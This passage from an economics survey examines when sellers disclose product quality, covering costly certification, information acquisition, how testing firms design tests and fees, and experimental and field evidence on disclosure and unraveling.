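Disclosure can also be too low when sellers have another way to reveal quality. In Daughety and Reinganum's *Communicating quality* (2008), better products cost more to make, so a high price can signal quality. Sellers reveal lower qualities through prices and higher ones through direct disclosure, which they use too little whatever disclosure costs. Daughety and Reinganum also suggested that excessive disclosure resulted largely from assuming that each consumer buys one unit. Celik's example shows that this claim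 was too broad, as they have since acknowledged.

Whether there is too much or too little disclosure also depends on whose welfare counts. Levin, Peck and Ye find that disclosure is excessive for total surplus but insufficient for consumer surplus. The same is true in Celik's example with the threshold of 0.21, where customers gain on average from every extra disclosure and the seller pays for it.

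### Whether to learn the score

So far, the seller has started with a score. In *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, Shavell (1994) asks how disclosure rules affect the decision to obtain one. The effect depends on whether the information can raise the value of what is for sale or is mere foreknowledge, which affects only who knows it first.

We start with foreknowledge and assume that showing a score is free. Three owners in four can have a machine inspected for 10, the rest would have to pay 60, and buyers cannot tell who has had an inspection. If buyers paid 50 for every uncertified machine, an owner could get a score, show it if it was above 50 and hide it otherwise. That option is worth 12.5 on average, which is more than 10, so all the owners with cheap inspections take it. Buyers cannot distinguish the owners who then hide low scores from those who have no score,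 so the price of an uncertified machine settles at 33.3.

Inspections cost 7.5 per owner overall and benefit nobody. Even owners who get inspected keep only 45.6 on average, compared with 50 if inspections did not exist. If the law required owners to disclose any score they had, an inspection would replace a certain 50 with a gamble that averages 50, so nobody would pay for one.

Now suppose that a workshop can use any machine scoring 80 or more for precision work, which adds 60 to the machine's value, but only if the workshop knows the score. An inspection then adds 12 to a machine's value on average, more than its cost of 10. An owner who must disclose the score and can charge buyers the full value receives that 12, and so pays for the inspection. If precision work added only 30, the inspection would add 6 on average, and the owner would rightly skip it. Owners who may hide bad scores pay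 for inspections in both cases, because they also count the value of being able to hide a bad score.

Shavell therefore concludes that voluntary disclosure gives sellers too much incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. Buyers, however, may need the freedom to stay silent if they are to do useful research. For example, a dealer looking to buy an old machine might spend 5 on research showing that it suits a profitable new use. If the law made the dealer reveal this before bargaining, the owner would raise the price and the dealer could not recover the 5.

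Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, distinguish good news that makes an improvement worthwhile from bad news that calls for a repair. Their example is a house that may have water under its foundations. The owner can put up an office building if a surveyor finds no water, and can limit the damage if the surveyor finds some. Under voluntary disclosure, sellers share the good news but hide the bad, so a survey whose only use is to guide repairs is wasted. Likewise, if a repair would add 10 to the value of any machine that scored below 20, its owner would still hide the score, because the repaired machine would sell for at most 30 and an uncertified one sells for 33.3.

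Shavell's result holds only if sellers know no more than buyers before they investigate. Bar-Gill and Porat point out that the owner of the house may have suspicions about the water. Even under mandatory disclosure, owners who expect good results then pay for a test so that buyers don't mistake them for owners who expect bad ones. The testing fee acts as a disclosure fee, with the owner's private expectation in place of the score. If expectations are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a test costs 10, four-fifths of owners pay for one even when the result is useless.

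Mandatory disclosure still does better than voluntary disclosure in Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model. But voluntary disclosure leads to more investigation, which can make it the better rule if owners face different inspection costs, if buyers can make repairs without knowing the result, or if sellers can make improvements before the sale. Bar-Gill and Porat also propose a compromise in which the seller must reveal what they know, but only after the contract is final. Bad news then doesn't reduce the price, but the buyer still learns what to repair.

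### A duty to disclose can stop sellers from testing

In their 1984 working paper *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, published in a journal in 1985, Matthews and Postlewaite consider sellers who don't initially know the quality of their products but can test them for free. According to Haghpanah and colleagues, the only equilibrium under voluntary disclosure is for sellers to test and disclose everything. If the law requires sellers to disclose any results they have, they do not test.

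When disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't assume that silent owners have not tested. If they did, they would pay 50, and any owner could profit by testing in secret and hiding a bad score. So buyers assume that every owner has tested, and the price of a machine with no disclosed score falls to zero, as in Grossman's and Milgrom's models. Owners who have not tested can't prove it, so they have to test to get anything for their machines.

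If owners obey a duty to disclose, a silent owner must be untested. Buyers pay 50, and testing brings no advantage. A risk-neutral owner would be indifferent to a free test, but an owner who faces any cost or dislikes risk at all would not test. Buyers therefore get no information under the duty to disclose, although they would get full information if owners were free to hide results.

The same logic applies when tests cost money. If every owner can be tested for 10 and disclosure is voluntary, all of them test and keep 40 on average, whereas under a duty to disclose they keep 50. If the test costs 30, voluntary disclosure has two stable outcomes. When buyers expect no testing, they pay 50 for an uncertified machine, and the option of hiding a bad score isn't worth 30. When buyers expect everyone to test, they pay nothing for an uncertified machine, so owners pay 30 for the test and keep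 20 on average. Pavan and Tirole (2023) call this tendency to gather as much information as others expect "expectation conformity" in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*.

A public list of tested machines would also let sellers avoid pointless testing, even without a duty to disclose. Haghpanah and colleagues note that if the market could see whether an asset had been tested, the seller could decline the test and keep the asset's full expected value.

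### Mandates, subsidies and useful tests

Whether less testing is good or bad depends on what buyers would do with the results. Less testing saves money in the machine market, but it may be harmful when the results concern product safety. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, accept that mandatory disclosure is better for consumers given what firms already know. But firms learn more about risks when they can keep bad findings to themselves, which can make voluntary disclosure better overall.

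The choice of rule doesn't matter if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, whether or not they were careless. Polinsky and Shavell find that such firms are indifferent about revealing risks. This liability works like Grossman's full warranty, because a buyer who will be fully compensated has no reason to pay less for a riskier product.

American rules on house sales show that a duty to disclose can still let sellers remain uninformed. Sellers of housing built before 1978 must disclose what they know about lead paint and hand over any inspection reports, according to the California Department of Public Health. An owner who has never had an inspection has no report to hand over, although buyers get ten days to test for themselves. In Virginia, a seller who finds mold with a home testing kit generally has no duty to tell buyers, but the listing agent probably does (Virginia Realtors,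 *Does a seller have to disclose results from a DIY mold test?*, 2026). Dye observes that a seller can escape liability for hiding information either by disclosing it or by never acquiring it.

One way to close that gap is to require the test as well as disclosure of its result, as the law does for new drugs. This makes sense only if the information is worth the cost of testing everyone. Another is to subsidize testing while keeping the duty to disclose. Suppose that an inspection costs 10 and adds 12 to a machine's value, but buyers can bargain for half the gain. The owner would receive only 6 and would not pay for the inspection, though society would benefit from it. With a subsidy of slightly more than 4, the owner would have the machine inspected, and the duty to disclose would ensure that buyers saw bad results too.

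If buyers cannot use the scores, a subsidy for disclosure alone just increases the waste. In the standard example, subsidizing half of a fee of 10 lowers the threshold from 20 to 10 and raises the share of owners who certify from 80 to 90 percent. Sellers lose less, but the average cost of certificates per owner, including the subsidized part, rises from 8 to 9, and taxpayers cover half of it.

Bar-Gill and Porat point out that under a voluntary disclosure rule, a buyer can still ask whether the seller investigated and found bad news. If the law requires a truthful answer, voluntary disclosure becomes mandatory, so a real right to silence has to include permission to lie when asked.

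## How a testing firm sets its fees and designs its test

Certificates do not change the average price of a machine, so the owners as a group lose whatever the inspector earns. In the version of *How to Sell Hard Information* published in 2022, Haghpanah and colleagues work out how much a testing firm can still earn from owners who have not yet learned their scores, and which test and fees it should choose.

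The inspector first announces a test, a testing fee and a disclosure fee. An owner who pays the testing fee learns the score and then decides whether to pay the disclosure fee to show it to buyers. Buyers who see no score can't tell whether the owner skipped the test or is hiding the result.

The test doesn't have to be exact, so the inspector can give good and bad machines the same score, as long as that score equals the average value of the machines that receive it.

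### Everything or nothing

Suppose the inspector measures every machine exactly, charges 49 for the test and lets owners show the result for free. As when the test cost 30, there are two equilibria. If buyers expect every owner to take the test, all owners do, and the inspector collects 49 out of a possible 50. If buyers expect no tests, nobody pays for one, and the inspector earns nothing.

Proposition 1 shows that the inspector can't avoid this problem through its choice of test and fees. If some equilibrium brings in revenue within ε of the maximum, another brings in no more than a constant times √ε. This is easy to check when fees leave owners with nothing and the lowest possible value is zero. An uncertified machine must then sell for nothing, or owners would skip the test. The testing fee must therefore equal what the chance to show a good score is worth to an owner who would otherwise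 get nothing. If buyers expect no tests, an owner can get 50 without one. The chance to show a good score is worth no more to that owner, so owners have no reason to take the test.

Haghpanah and colleagues therefore judge each combination of test and fees by the inspector's revenue in the worst equilibrium, and look for the combination that makes this revenue highest. Because the owner and the inspector divide a fixed total, the equilibrium that is worst for the inspector is best for the owner.

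### A machine worth 0 or 1

In the main example, an asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability, like a machine that is either faulty or sound. Testing is free, and the testing firm charges only for disclosure. Its revenue can't exceed 0.5, the asset's average value.

With an exact test and a disclosure fee below 0.5, owners of sound machines always certify. If they all stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5 for a machine, but the owner of a sound one could keep more than that by certifying. Half of owners pay the fee, so revenue approaches 0.25 as the fee approaches 0.5.

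A higher fee might bring in more revenue. At a fee of 0.9, owners of sound machines still certify if buyers pay nothing for uncertified machines, and the firm earns 0.45. But at any fee of 0.5 or more, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody certifies, so the firm's guaranteed revenue falls to zero.

The inspector can do better by adding a middle score of 3/4, which machines receive with these probabilities:

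| | Score 0 | Score 3/4 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty machine | 8/9 | 1/9 | 0 |
| Sound machine | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

A sound machine is three times as likely as a faulty one to get the middle score, so machines with that score are worth 3/4 on average. The 5/9 of owners with the middle or top score certify, so a fee just below one half now brings in almost 0.28. The extra revenue comes from the one in nine owners of faulty machines who now have a score worth paying to show.

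The inspector can't push this much further with the same three scores. Let p be the probability that a faulty machine gets the middle score, and 3p the probability that a sound one does. If buyers expected owners with the middle score to stay silent, they would pay 3p/(1 + 3p) for an uncertified machine. An owner with a score of 3/4 would keep about 1/4 by certifying. To rule out an equilibrium in which these owners stay silent, the inspector needs

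1/4 > 3p/(1 + 3p),

which means that p must be less than 1/9. At a fee just below one half, the condition still holds when p is exactly 1/9. If p were 1/6, these owners could stay silent, only a quarter of owners would pay, and revenue could drop to 0.125.

### Where the exponential comes from

Adding more scores raises the guarantee further. The test is constrained by the threshold gap, which is the difference between a threshold score and the average score below it. If the gap is larger than the fee at every threshold where sellers might stop disclosing, none of those thresholds can be an equilibrium. But a gap much larger than the fee is wasteful, because the inspector could have passed more faulty machines. In the best test, the gap is the same at every score in an interval, and the inspector sets the fee very slightly below it.

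As before, let F(τ) be the share of scores below τ and G(τ) the area under F up to τ. The gap is G/F, and F is the derivative of G, so a constant gap of c means that

G′(τ)/G(τ) = 1/c.

A function that grows at a constant proportional rate is exponential, so G is a multiple of e^(τ/c), and so is F. In the example c is one half and no score exceeds 1, which gives

F(τ) = e^(2(τ − 1)) for τ between 1/2 and 1.

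At τ = 1/2 this equals 1/e, or about 0.37. That is the share of machines that fail, with a score of 0. The rest get scores between 1/2 and 1, and higher scores are more common than lower ones. Every sound machine passes, as do about 26 percent of faulty ones. The guarantee is

½(1 − 1/e) ≈ 0.32.

The lower tail of the Laplace distribution had the same constant gap, and a fee just below the gap did not stop anyone there from disclosing either. The distribution was given in that market, but here the inspector creates it by choosing the test.

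Proposition 3 covers any asset with two possible values. If H is the high value, L the low one and μ the average, the best disclosure fee is H − μ, testing is free, and the guarantee is

(H − μ)(1 − e^(−(μ − L)/(H − μ))).

The fee can't exceed H − μ, because that is all the owner of a perfect machine gains by certifying when buyers expect owners not to certify. The inspector can therefore guarantee a smaller share of the maximum revenue when more machines are sound. The share is 95 percent if one machine in ten is sound, but only 11 percent if nine in ten are. By Proposition 2, the formula is also an upper limit for any other distribution with the same average, highest and lowest values.

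### Why owners take a test they would rather avoid

Since owners cannot prove that they skipped the test, the inspector only needs to make secret testing tempting. Suppose buyers expect no tests and pay μ for every machine. An owner who takes the test anyway will show the score only if s − c is more than μ. The temptation works if the testing fee, t, satisfies

t < E[max(s − μ − c, 0)].

The right-hand side is an option value, because the owner gains from a high score and loses only the testing fee from a low one. Haghpanah and colleagues call this condition the participation constraint. If it holds, all owners take the test in every equilibrium. Buyers who expect some testing pay less than μ when an owner shows no score, which increases the gain from showing a good one. If the constraint fails, there is an equilibrium in which no owner takes the test.

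In the standard example with an exact test, the option is worth (50 − c)²/200. Once owners have taken the test, the threshold is 2c as usual, so a share 1 − c/50 of them pay the disclosure fee. The inspector can therefore guarantee almost

(50 − c)²/200 + c(1 − c/50),

which is highest when c is 16.7. The table compares this with other arrangements. The last two rows apply the exponential test to evenly spread scores.

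| Arrangement | Testing fee | Disclosure fee | Guaranteed revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact test, testing fee only | 12.5 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Exact test, disclosure fee only | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |
| Exact test, both fees | 5.6 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Best test, disclosure fee only | 0 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| Best test, both fees | 2.8 | 24.0 | 21.1 |

Proposition 2 also shows that the best arrangement always includes a disclosure fee. If a firm with an exact test and a testing fee of 12.5 adds a disclosure fee of 1, it must lower the testing fee by about 0.5, because an owner whom buyers expected to skip the test would pay the disclosure fee only for scores above 50, which is half of them. But the disclosure fee brings in nearly 1 per owner. In equilibrium buyers expect everyone to have taken the test, so almost every owner pays to show the score.

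This advantage disappears if the test is pass/fail. The best pass/fail test separates machines worth more than 50 from the rest, which gives scores of 75 and 25. Owners with a score of 25 never pay to show it. A disclosure fee of 1 then brings in 0.5 per owner and lowers the testing fee by the same amount, so the guarantee stays at 12.5. Haghpanah and colleagues show in Propositions 5 and 6 that an inspector limited to pass/fail tests can do no better than to use testing fees, and an inspector limited to testing fees can do no better than to use a pass/fail test. A regulator who imposed either limit could therefore help owners. In the standard example, the guarantee would fall from 21.1 to 12.5, although owners would still be paying for information that nobody uses.

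### What the best test looks like

With both fees, the best test in the standard example fails the worst 24 percent of machines and gives them a score of 12. The best 16 percent get a score of 92. The remaining machines get scores between 36 and 66, distributed exponentially, with higher scores again more common. Every owner whose machine passes pays to certify it.

The separate top score makes a testing fee possible. Even if buyers paid 50 for an uncertified machine, an owner with a 92 could certify it and keep 68. Owners would take a free test whatever buyers expected, so the inspector can charge a small fee for it without losing them. By Proposition 4, the testing fee is positive whenever values have a log-concave distribution with a positive density, such as the uniform. In the example with values of 0 and 1, the disclosure fee equals the full 0.5 that a perfect score could add, so the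 inspector cannot also charge for the test.

Even when the inspector has to pay to run a test, there is a best test of the same form, as long as blurring a test never makes it more expensive to run. The inspector also cannot guarantee more revenue by selling an owner several pieces of evidence and letting the owner choose which to show.

Credit rating agencies charge in a similar way. Since the 1970s, the companies and governments that issue bonds have paid for their own ratings. An agency often gives the issuer a preliminary rating in private and typically collects its full fee only if the issuer completes the process. It sometimes charges a smaller fee if the issuer abandons the rating. Investors do not learn about ratings that issuers decided not to use. Large disclosure fees and small testing fees fit the last row of the table, but they may exist simply because few issuers would want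 to pay in advance for a rating that might embarrass them.

### Owners who already know their scores

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, found that a monopoly tester dealing with sellers who know their own quality does best by revealing only whether quality meets some minimal standard. As Haghpanah and colleagues describe the model, a seller who takes the test cannot hide the result, and the tester takes the entire surplus with a test that reveals almost nothing.

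Suppose owners know their machines' scores, and the inspector charges 49 to certify that a machine is not worthless. If every owner with a score above zero buys the certificate, certified machines are worth 50 on average and sell for 50. Buyers assume that a machine without a certificate is worthless. Each of these owners therefore pays 49 and keeps 1, whether the machine is worth 3 or 100. The inspector collects nearly all of the sale price, even though buyers learn only that the machine is not worthless.

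In this simple version, the result depends on what buyers pay for an uncertified machine. If they paid 50, no owner would spend 49 on a certificate, because a certified machine would also sell for 50.

Lizzeri's sellers are vulnerable to the tester because they know more than buyers about their own quality, so buyers take a refusal to be tested as a sign of low quality. If sellers knew no more than buyers, they could refuse the test openly and keep the full average value. In Haghpanah and colleagues' model, the tester earns money from uninformed sellers only because buyers can't observe the refusal.

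### When the seller can choose the test

In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) also start with an uninformed seller but let the seller choose among tests. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if they see a result, and any test may fail to produce one.

Suppose that one machine test in five yields no result, whatever the machine's quality, and that owners can choose the pass mark of a pass/fail test. If buyers expected a pass mark of 50, they would pay 33.3 for a machine without a certificate. An owner could then secretly lower the pass mark to 33.3 and certify machines worth between 33.3 and 50, which would otherwise sell for 33.3. That would raise the average price from 50 to 51.1.

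A pass mark of 30.9 is the only one at which owners gain nothing by switching. It equals the threshold when one owner in five had no score, and it is also the lowest possible non-disclosure price. DeMarzo and colleagues call the general result, that sellers choose the test and disclosure policy that minimize the non-disclosure price, the minimum principle. An exact test would give the same price, so pass/fail tests should prevail if they are even slightly cheaper or more reliable.

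Such tests are too easy for anyone who wants prices to match true values. In this example, a pass mark of about 57 would give the smallest average squared error in prices of any pass/fail test. A seller would not choose this pass mark voluntarily, but would use it if a regulator banned easier tests.

A monopoly certifier raises the pass mark for a different reason. DeMarzo and colleagues suppose that sellers differ in how costly they find it to take a test, apart from any fee. In their numerical example, converted to the machine scale, a machine is worth 0 or 100 with equal probability, and the private cost averages 20. When sellers choose the test and pay no fee, about 47 percent take it. The monopolist charges 4.2, and only 30 percent take the test, so it earns about 1.3 per seller, counting those who don't take it. Because fewer sellers take the test, buyers are less suspicious of those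 who disclose nothing, so the non-disclosure price rises from 43.9 to 46.6, and the pass mark rises with it.

DeMarzo and colleagues argue that their certifier needs only an upfront fee, because a seller deciding whether to take the test cares only about the total fee they expect to pay. This is compatible with Haghpanah and colleagues' finding that a disclosure fee is always worth charging, because only DeMarzo and colleagues focus on the equilibrium that is best for the certifier. If Haghpanah and colleagues did the same, an exact test with a high upfront fee would be enough in their model too.

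Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, allow the seller's cost of giving up the good to depend on its quality. Their profit-maximizing certifier leaves some sellers uninformed, so disclosure is partial, as in Dye's model. A regulator seeking maximum transparency would prefer a less precise signal than the certifier does.

### A certifier whose reports buyers misread

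A certifier can also profit from error without designing it into the test. In Bertomeu and colleagues' model, sellers know their exact values, but buyers misread certificates. The certifier takes the amount of error as given and sets a single fee. If the fee is below a critical level, c₀, every seller certifies.

In the earlier market, where scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the certifier's best fee is about 5.8 if buyers read certificates perfectly. About 77 percent of owners pay it, which brings in 4.5 per owner. If buyers read certificates with errors that also have a standard deviation of 10, c₀ is about 13.5. Everyone pays a fee just below that, so the certifier collects almost 13.5 per owner, about three times as much, even though the certificate tells buyers less.

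Above c₀ there are two thresholds. At the upper one, the certifier would earn less by raising its fee. Half of owners pay a fee of 14, which brings in 7, but only a third pay a fee of 15, which brings in 5. At the lower one, a higher fee attracts more customers, so revenue would rise without limit. Bertomeu and colleagues exclude this outcome by selecting the *least-cost equilibrium*, the one in which the certifier earns the least.

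In their Proposition 2, the outcome depends on the ratio of the standard deviation of errors to that of values. When the ratio is below about 0.37, the least-cost equilibrium is at the upper threshold, and a higher fee would drive customers away as usual. When the ratio is higher, the equilibrium switches to the lower threshold and certification becomes more widespread. The certifier earns c₀, which rises with the amount of error.

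In the second case, no fee below c₀ is optimal, because the certifier could always charge slightly more, but at c₀ itself about a quarter of owners stop paying. The exact equilibrium in the machine market therefore has a fee of about 14.4, which 94 percent of owners pay. This equilibrium relies on the lower threshold, where a market would be unlikely to stay. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because real fees come in whole cents, and a certifier who charged one cent less than c₀ would sell to everyone and earn practically the same amount.

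Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that this could explain why companies buy environmental, social and governance ratings that critics consider expensive and unreliable. If so, rules that make ratings more accurate could reduce the number of companies that buy them. Even with error, the certifier cannot take everything, because c₀ never exceeds about 16 in the machine market.

### Worst cases and rival testers

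Haghpanah and colleagues' case for noisy tests depends on the inspector's fear of a bad equilibrium. An inspector who could count on the best equilibrium would use an exact test and, in the standard example, charge almost 50 for it. The fear is reasonable for a new firm, whose customers would all prefer that nobody used it, but less obviously so for an established rating agency. If investors have treated unrated bonds with suspicion for decades, a single issuer can't persuade them to stop, and the agency may be able to rely on that suspicion when it sets its fees.

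The best test protects the inspector against pessimistic assumptions about which equilibrium will arise, but not against mistakes in setting the fee. In the example with values of 0 and 1, if the inspector uses the exponential test and charges 0.51 instead of just under 0.50, the only equilibrium is one in which nobody certifies. An exact test at the same fee would still have an equilibrium in which half of owners certify. The exponential test keeps the gap equal to the intended fee across an interval, so a small overcharge drives away all the customers. An inspector who was unsure how many machines were sound would have to set the fee lower to allow for error, and accept less than 0.32.

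These models also have only one tester. With several, an owner could take more than one test and show only the most favorable result, which might leave owners with more of the surplus. But buyers who saw one certificate might wonder why there were not two, and owners could end up paying for several. Haghpanah and colleagues leave open which effect would be stronger. In Lizzeri's model, competition between testers can lead to full revelation of quality. That helps buyers who can use the information, but lower fees don't necessarily help owners as a group, because more owners then pay them.

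Haghpanah and colleagues also assume that the inspector sticks to the announced test. Once buyers trust the scores, the inspector could pass one more faulty machine and collect another fee of almost one half, and buyers would not notice immediately. If buyers expected the inspector to do this, they would pay less for certified machines from the start. The usual justification for the assumption is that the inspector wants to protect its reputation, but Haghpanah and colleagues do not derive the commitment.

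## Evidence from experiments and markets

In the machine market, a fee and partly naive buyers can leave exactly the same scores hidden, so the two explanations cannot be told apart from certificate data alone. Prices would help, since naive buyers overpay for uncertified machines, but identifying overpayment requires knowing the hidden scores. Experimenters know the scores because they assign them. They also set the fee and decide what to tell buyers, so they can rule out explanations that remain open to dispute in field studies.

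### Free disclosure in the laboratory

Blind bidding is the practice of asking cinemas to bid for films they have not seen. Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of Blind Bidding in Sealed-bid Auctions*, ran laboratory markets in which sellers knew an item's quality and bidders did not. Sellers could reveal the quality for free or sell the item blind. The equilibrium in which bidders assume the worst about items sold blind predicted behavior well, but the markets took time to reach it because the unraveling happened through actual trading. Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) review the experiment in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning* and report that disclosure rose over 16 to 22 rounds but remained incomplete.

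Later experiments have given the theory less support. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had senders with private information decide whether to show it to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence, judging by both their stated beliefs and their actions. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average and explained much of their withholding.

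Those accurate beliefs suggest that the senders understood the game. They stayed silent because it earned them more, as the owner of a poor machine would skip certification if buyers offered too much for uncertified machines. Naive receivers are therefore the best explanation for the silence in this experiment, which involved no fee.

Receivers lacked skepticism when they got no repeated feedback, and feedback moved play toward the equilibrium. This may be why the blind-bidding markets did comparatively well, since a bidder who overpays for an item loses money and has a reason to bid less next time. Competition between sellers is a less reliable way to make buyers skeptical. In a 2018 experiment by Stefan Penczynski and Sihong Zhang, which Benndorf and colleagues summarize, buyers were not skeptical enough, especially when sellers competed.

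### Senders who choose which evidence to show

A seller with one certificate can only show or hide it, but a seller with fifty inspection reports can choose to show the best one. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations in an experiment with 414 students, based on Milgrom's game in which the buyer can take in only a few facts.

An urn was red or yellow with equal probability. It contained balls marked A, B, C or D, with better letters relatively more common if the urn was red. The sender saw the urn's color and a random draw of N balls, and could show the receiver up to K of them. The receiver then stated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the stated probability was higher, and receivers were more likely to win a prize when it was more accurate. Everyone knew N and K. Each student played 30 rounds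 in one role, with a new partner each time. After every round, students learned the urn's color and the N balls drawn. Farina and colleagues analyzed the last 15 rounds.

To measure how much senders revealed, they calculated the correlation between the urn's color and the guesses that an ideal receiver would have made knowing how senders typically behaved. A correlation of 1 would mean that this receiver always guessed correctly.

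| Balls the sender could show | Balls the sender saw | Share of permitted balls shown | Correlation | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 50 | 100% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 3 | 63% | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 10 | 95% | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 50 | 97% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The first row is closest to the machine market. In theory, senders show every ball except perhaps a D, because showing a D is no better than staying silent. Senders should therefore have shown at least 78 percent of balls, but they showed only 66 percent. So in at least 12 of every 100 rounds, a sender hid a ball better than a D.

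When senders had plenty of balls to choose from, they almost stopped hiding and showed their best ones instead. 56 percent of senders followed the theoretical strategy in at least 80 percent of the rounds. A rule requiring senders to show K balls would change little here, because they already show that many.

Receivers partly understood this, giving less weight to a good ball when the sender had more to choose from. But they were too optimistic under every combination of N and K, and their mistakes were about as large when senders selected evidence as when senders hid it. These errors persisted through at least 15 rounds of complete feedback, so feedback does not fully remove naivety.

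Every sender in this experiment had evidence and none paid a fee, so the remaining explanations are naive receivers and senders' own preferences, and both mattered. A minority of senders showed their best balls when the urn was red but held them back when it was yellow, although they would have earned more by showing them. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception averse. Their restraint helps explain why messages were much more informative than predicted when senders saw 50 balls.

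It also makes the figure of 66 percent harder to interpret. Some senders with a good ball from a yellow urn may have hidden it because showing it would mislead. Their silence is informative, and Farina and colleagues find in simulations that forcing such senders to disclose has ambiguous effects. The share of hidden evidence is therefore a poor measure of receivers' naivety, and researchers also need to look at receivers' guesses.

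In an experiment by Heiny, Li and Tolksdorf, described by Benndorf and colleagues, consumers revealed private data to competing firms about two-thirds of the time. People may simply dislike revealing such data, and that dislike would act like a private fee that the experimenter did not set.

Senders can also misjudge how skeptical receivers are. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, Farina and Leccese (2025) increased the number of attributes a sender could disclose from one to two. Senders then disclosed more unfavorable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anything missing, particularly when a sender showed one attribute and hid the other. Receivers did not become more skeptical. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, by contrast, senders stayed silent because they correctly expected receivers to be lenient.

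### An experiment that varies the fee

Benndorf and colleagues removed naive buyers by having a computer play the employers. Six participants played workers whose productivities were 607, 582, 551, 510, 448 and 200. Each could pay a fee to reveal their productivity and receive it as a wage, or stay silent for free. The computer paid every silent worker the true average productivity of the silent group. All six workers knew the six productivities and the wage rule.

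The fee was 100 in some groups and 28 in others. At both fees, in the only equilibrium, every worker except the one at 200 discloses. The scores are far enough apart that even the higher fee does not stop unraveling, as the following table shows.

| Best worker still silent | Wage if silent | Kept after disclosing, fee of 100 | Kept after disclosing, fee of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 607 | 483 | 507 | 579 |
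| 582 | 458 | 482 | 554 |
| 551 | 427 | 451 | 523 |
| 510 | 386 | 410 | 482 |
| 448 | 324 | 348 | 420 |

At a fee of 100, each worker gains by disclosing only if all the better workers disclose. If the top worker stays silent, everyone else does too. The second-best worker then receives 483, and would keep 482 after paying the fee to disclose. At a fee of 28, the top three workers gain by disclosing even if nobody else does.

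In half of the groups, workers chose without seeing the others' choices. In the rest, they had five minutes to revise their choices as often as they liked, while seeing everyone's current choice and what they would earn from each option. Only the final choices counted. The table shows how often the five workers who should have disclosed did so.

| Fee | Could workers see others' choices? | Groups | Share disclosing | Groups in equilibrium |
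|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 11 | 55% | 0% |
| 28 | No | 10 | 78% | 30% |
| 100 | Yes | 12 | 67% | 42% |
| 28 | Yes | 11 | 95% | 73% |

The lower fee raised disclosure by 23 points when choices were hidden and by 28 points when they were visible. In the standard example, a lower fee increases disclosure by moving the equilibrium threshold. That cannot explain the increase here, because the equilibrium is the same at both fees.

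Benndorf and colleagues explain the results with a model of limited reasoning. A level-0 worker does not think strategically, a level-1 worker assumes that everyone else is at level 0, and so on. Suppose level-0 workers stay silent. With hidden choices and a fee of 100, the top worker needs only level 1 to see that disclosing is profitable, but the fifth needs level 5. At a fee of 28, nobody needs more than level 2. When workers can see the others' choices, level 1 is always enough, although at the higher fee a single level-0 worker near the top can still stop the unraveling.

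The model fits the pattern well, and a version that Benndorf and colleagues calibrated on data from a similar game also predicted the disclosure rates of individual workers. But the lower fee also raises the worker's gain from disclosing, from about 24 at a fee of 100 to about 96 at a fee of 28 in every row of the first table, and people may take more care when more money is at stake. All choices also started at "conceal", so participants who did nothing counted as concealing. An experiment that changed the number of reasoning steps while keeping the gain from disclosing fixed would separate the effect of higher stakes from the model's explanation. Letting workers see others' choices comes close to this, and its effect was smaller and only weakly significant.

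Either way, sellers can hide scores by mistake even when buyers make no errors. This adds a fifth explanation of silence to the other four, which is that sellers overestimate what they will get by staying silent. It also means that buyers should sometimes be less harsh toward silent sellers than the theory recommends. For example, if the worker at 551 stays silent by mistake while the other good workers disclose, the two silent workers average 375.5, but an employer who assumed the worst would offer 200.

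### Labels, hygiene grades and house prices

Outside the laboratory, disclosure is often incomplete even where it looks cheap. In the best-known case, Alan Mathios (2000) studied nutrition labels on salad dressing before and after an American law made them compulsory. According to a summary by Benndorf and colleagues, all the low-fat dressings already carried a label before the law, while fattier ones often did not.

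This is the threshold pattern, and several explanations predict it. The least likely is that manufacturers had no score to disclose, because they know the recipe and can have the product analyzed. A disclosure fee could explain the pattern only if it were large. If scores are evenly spread and buyers are skeptical, hiding the worst 30 percent of products takes a fee of 15 percent of the value of the best one, and printing a label on a mass-market bottle costs far less. The pattern fits better with naive shoppers, who are not skeptical enough of a missing label, or with shoppers who disagree about which scores are good. Some people buy dressing for its taste and may see low fat as a bad sign, in which case no single interpretation of a missing label is the worst for everyone. These last two explanations can't be told apart just by looking at which products carried labels.

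Restaurant hygiene grades leave fewer possible explanations for concealment. When a public inspector grades every restaurant, posting the grade costs almost nothing, and hardly any diner prefers a dirty kitchen. Farina and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie among those that found more concealment in this market than unraveling predicts. In a 2018 study by Bederson and colleagues, restaurants with better results were more likely to post them. A natural explanation is that diners are naive and don't infer a poor grade from a hidden one. Another, which is harder to rule out, is that some diners don't know an inspection took place, so a restaurant that hides its grade looks to them like one that has none.

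If all restaurants faced the same fee and the same diners, disclosure would jump from zero to 100% at a single score. The gradual rise in the 2018 study means that restaurants differ in some way, perhaps in what posting costs them or in what they think diners will conclude.

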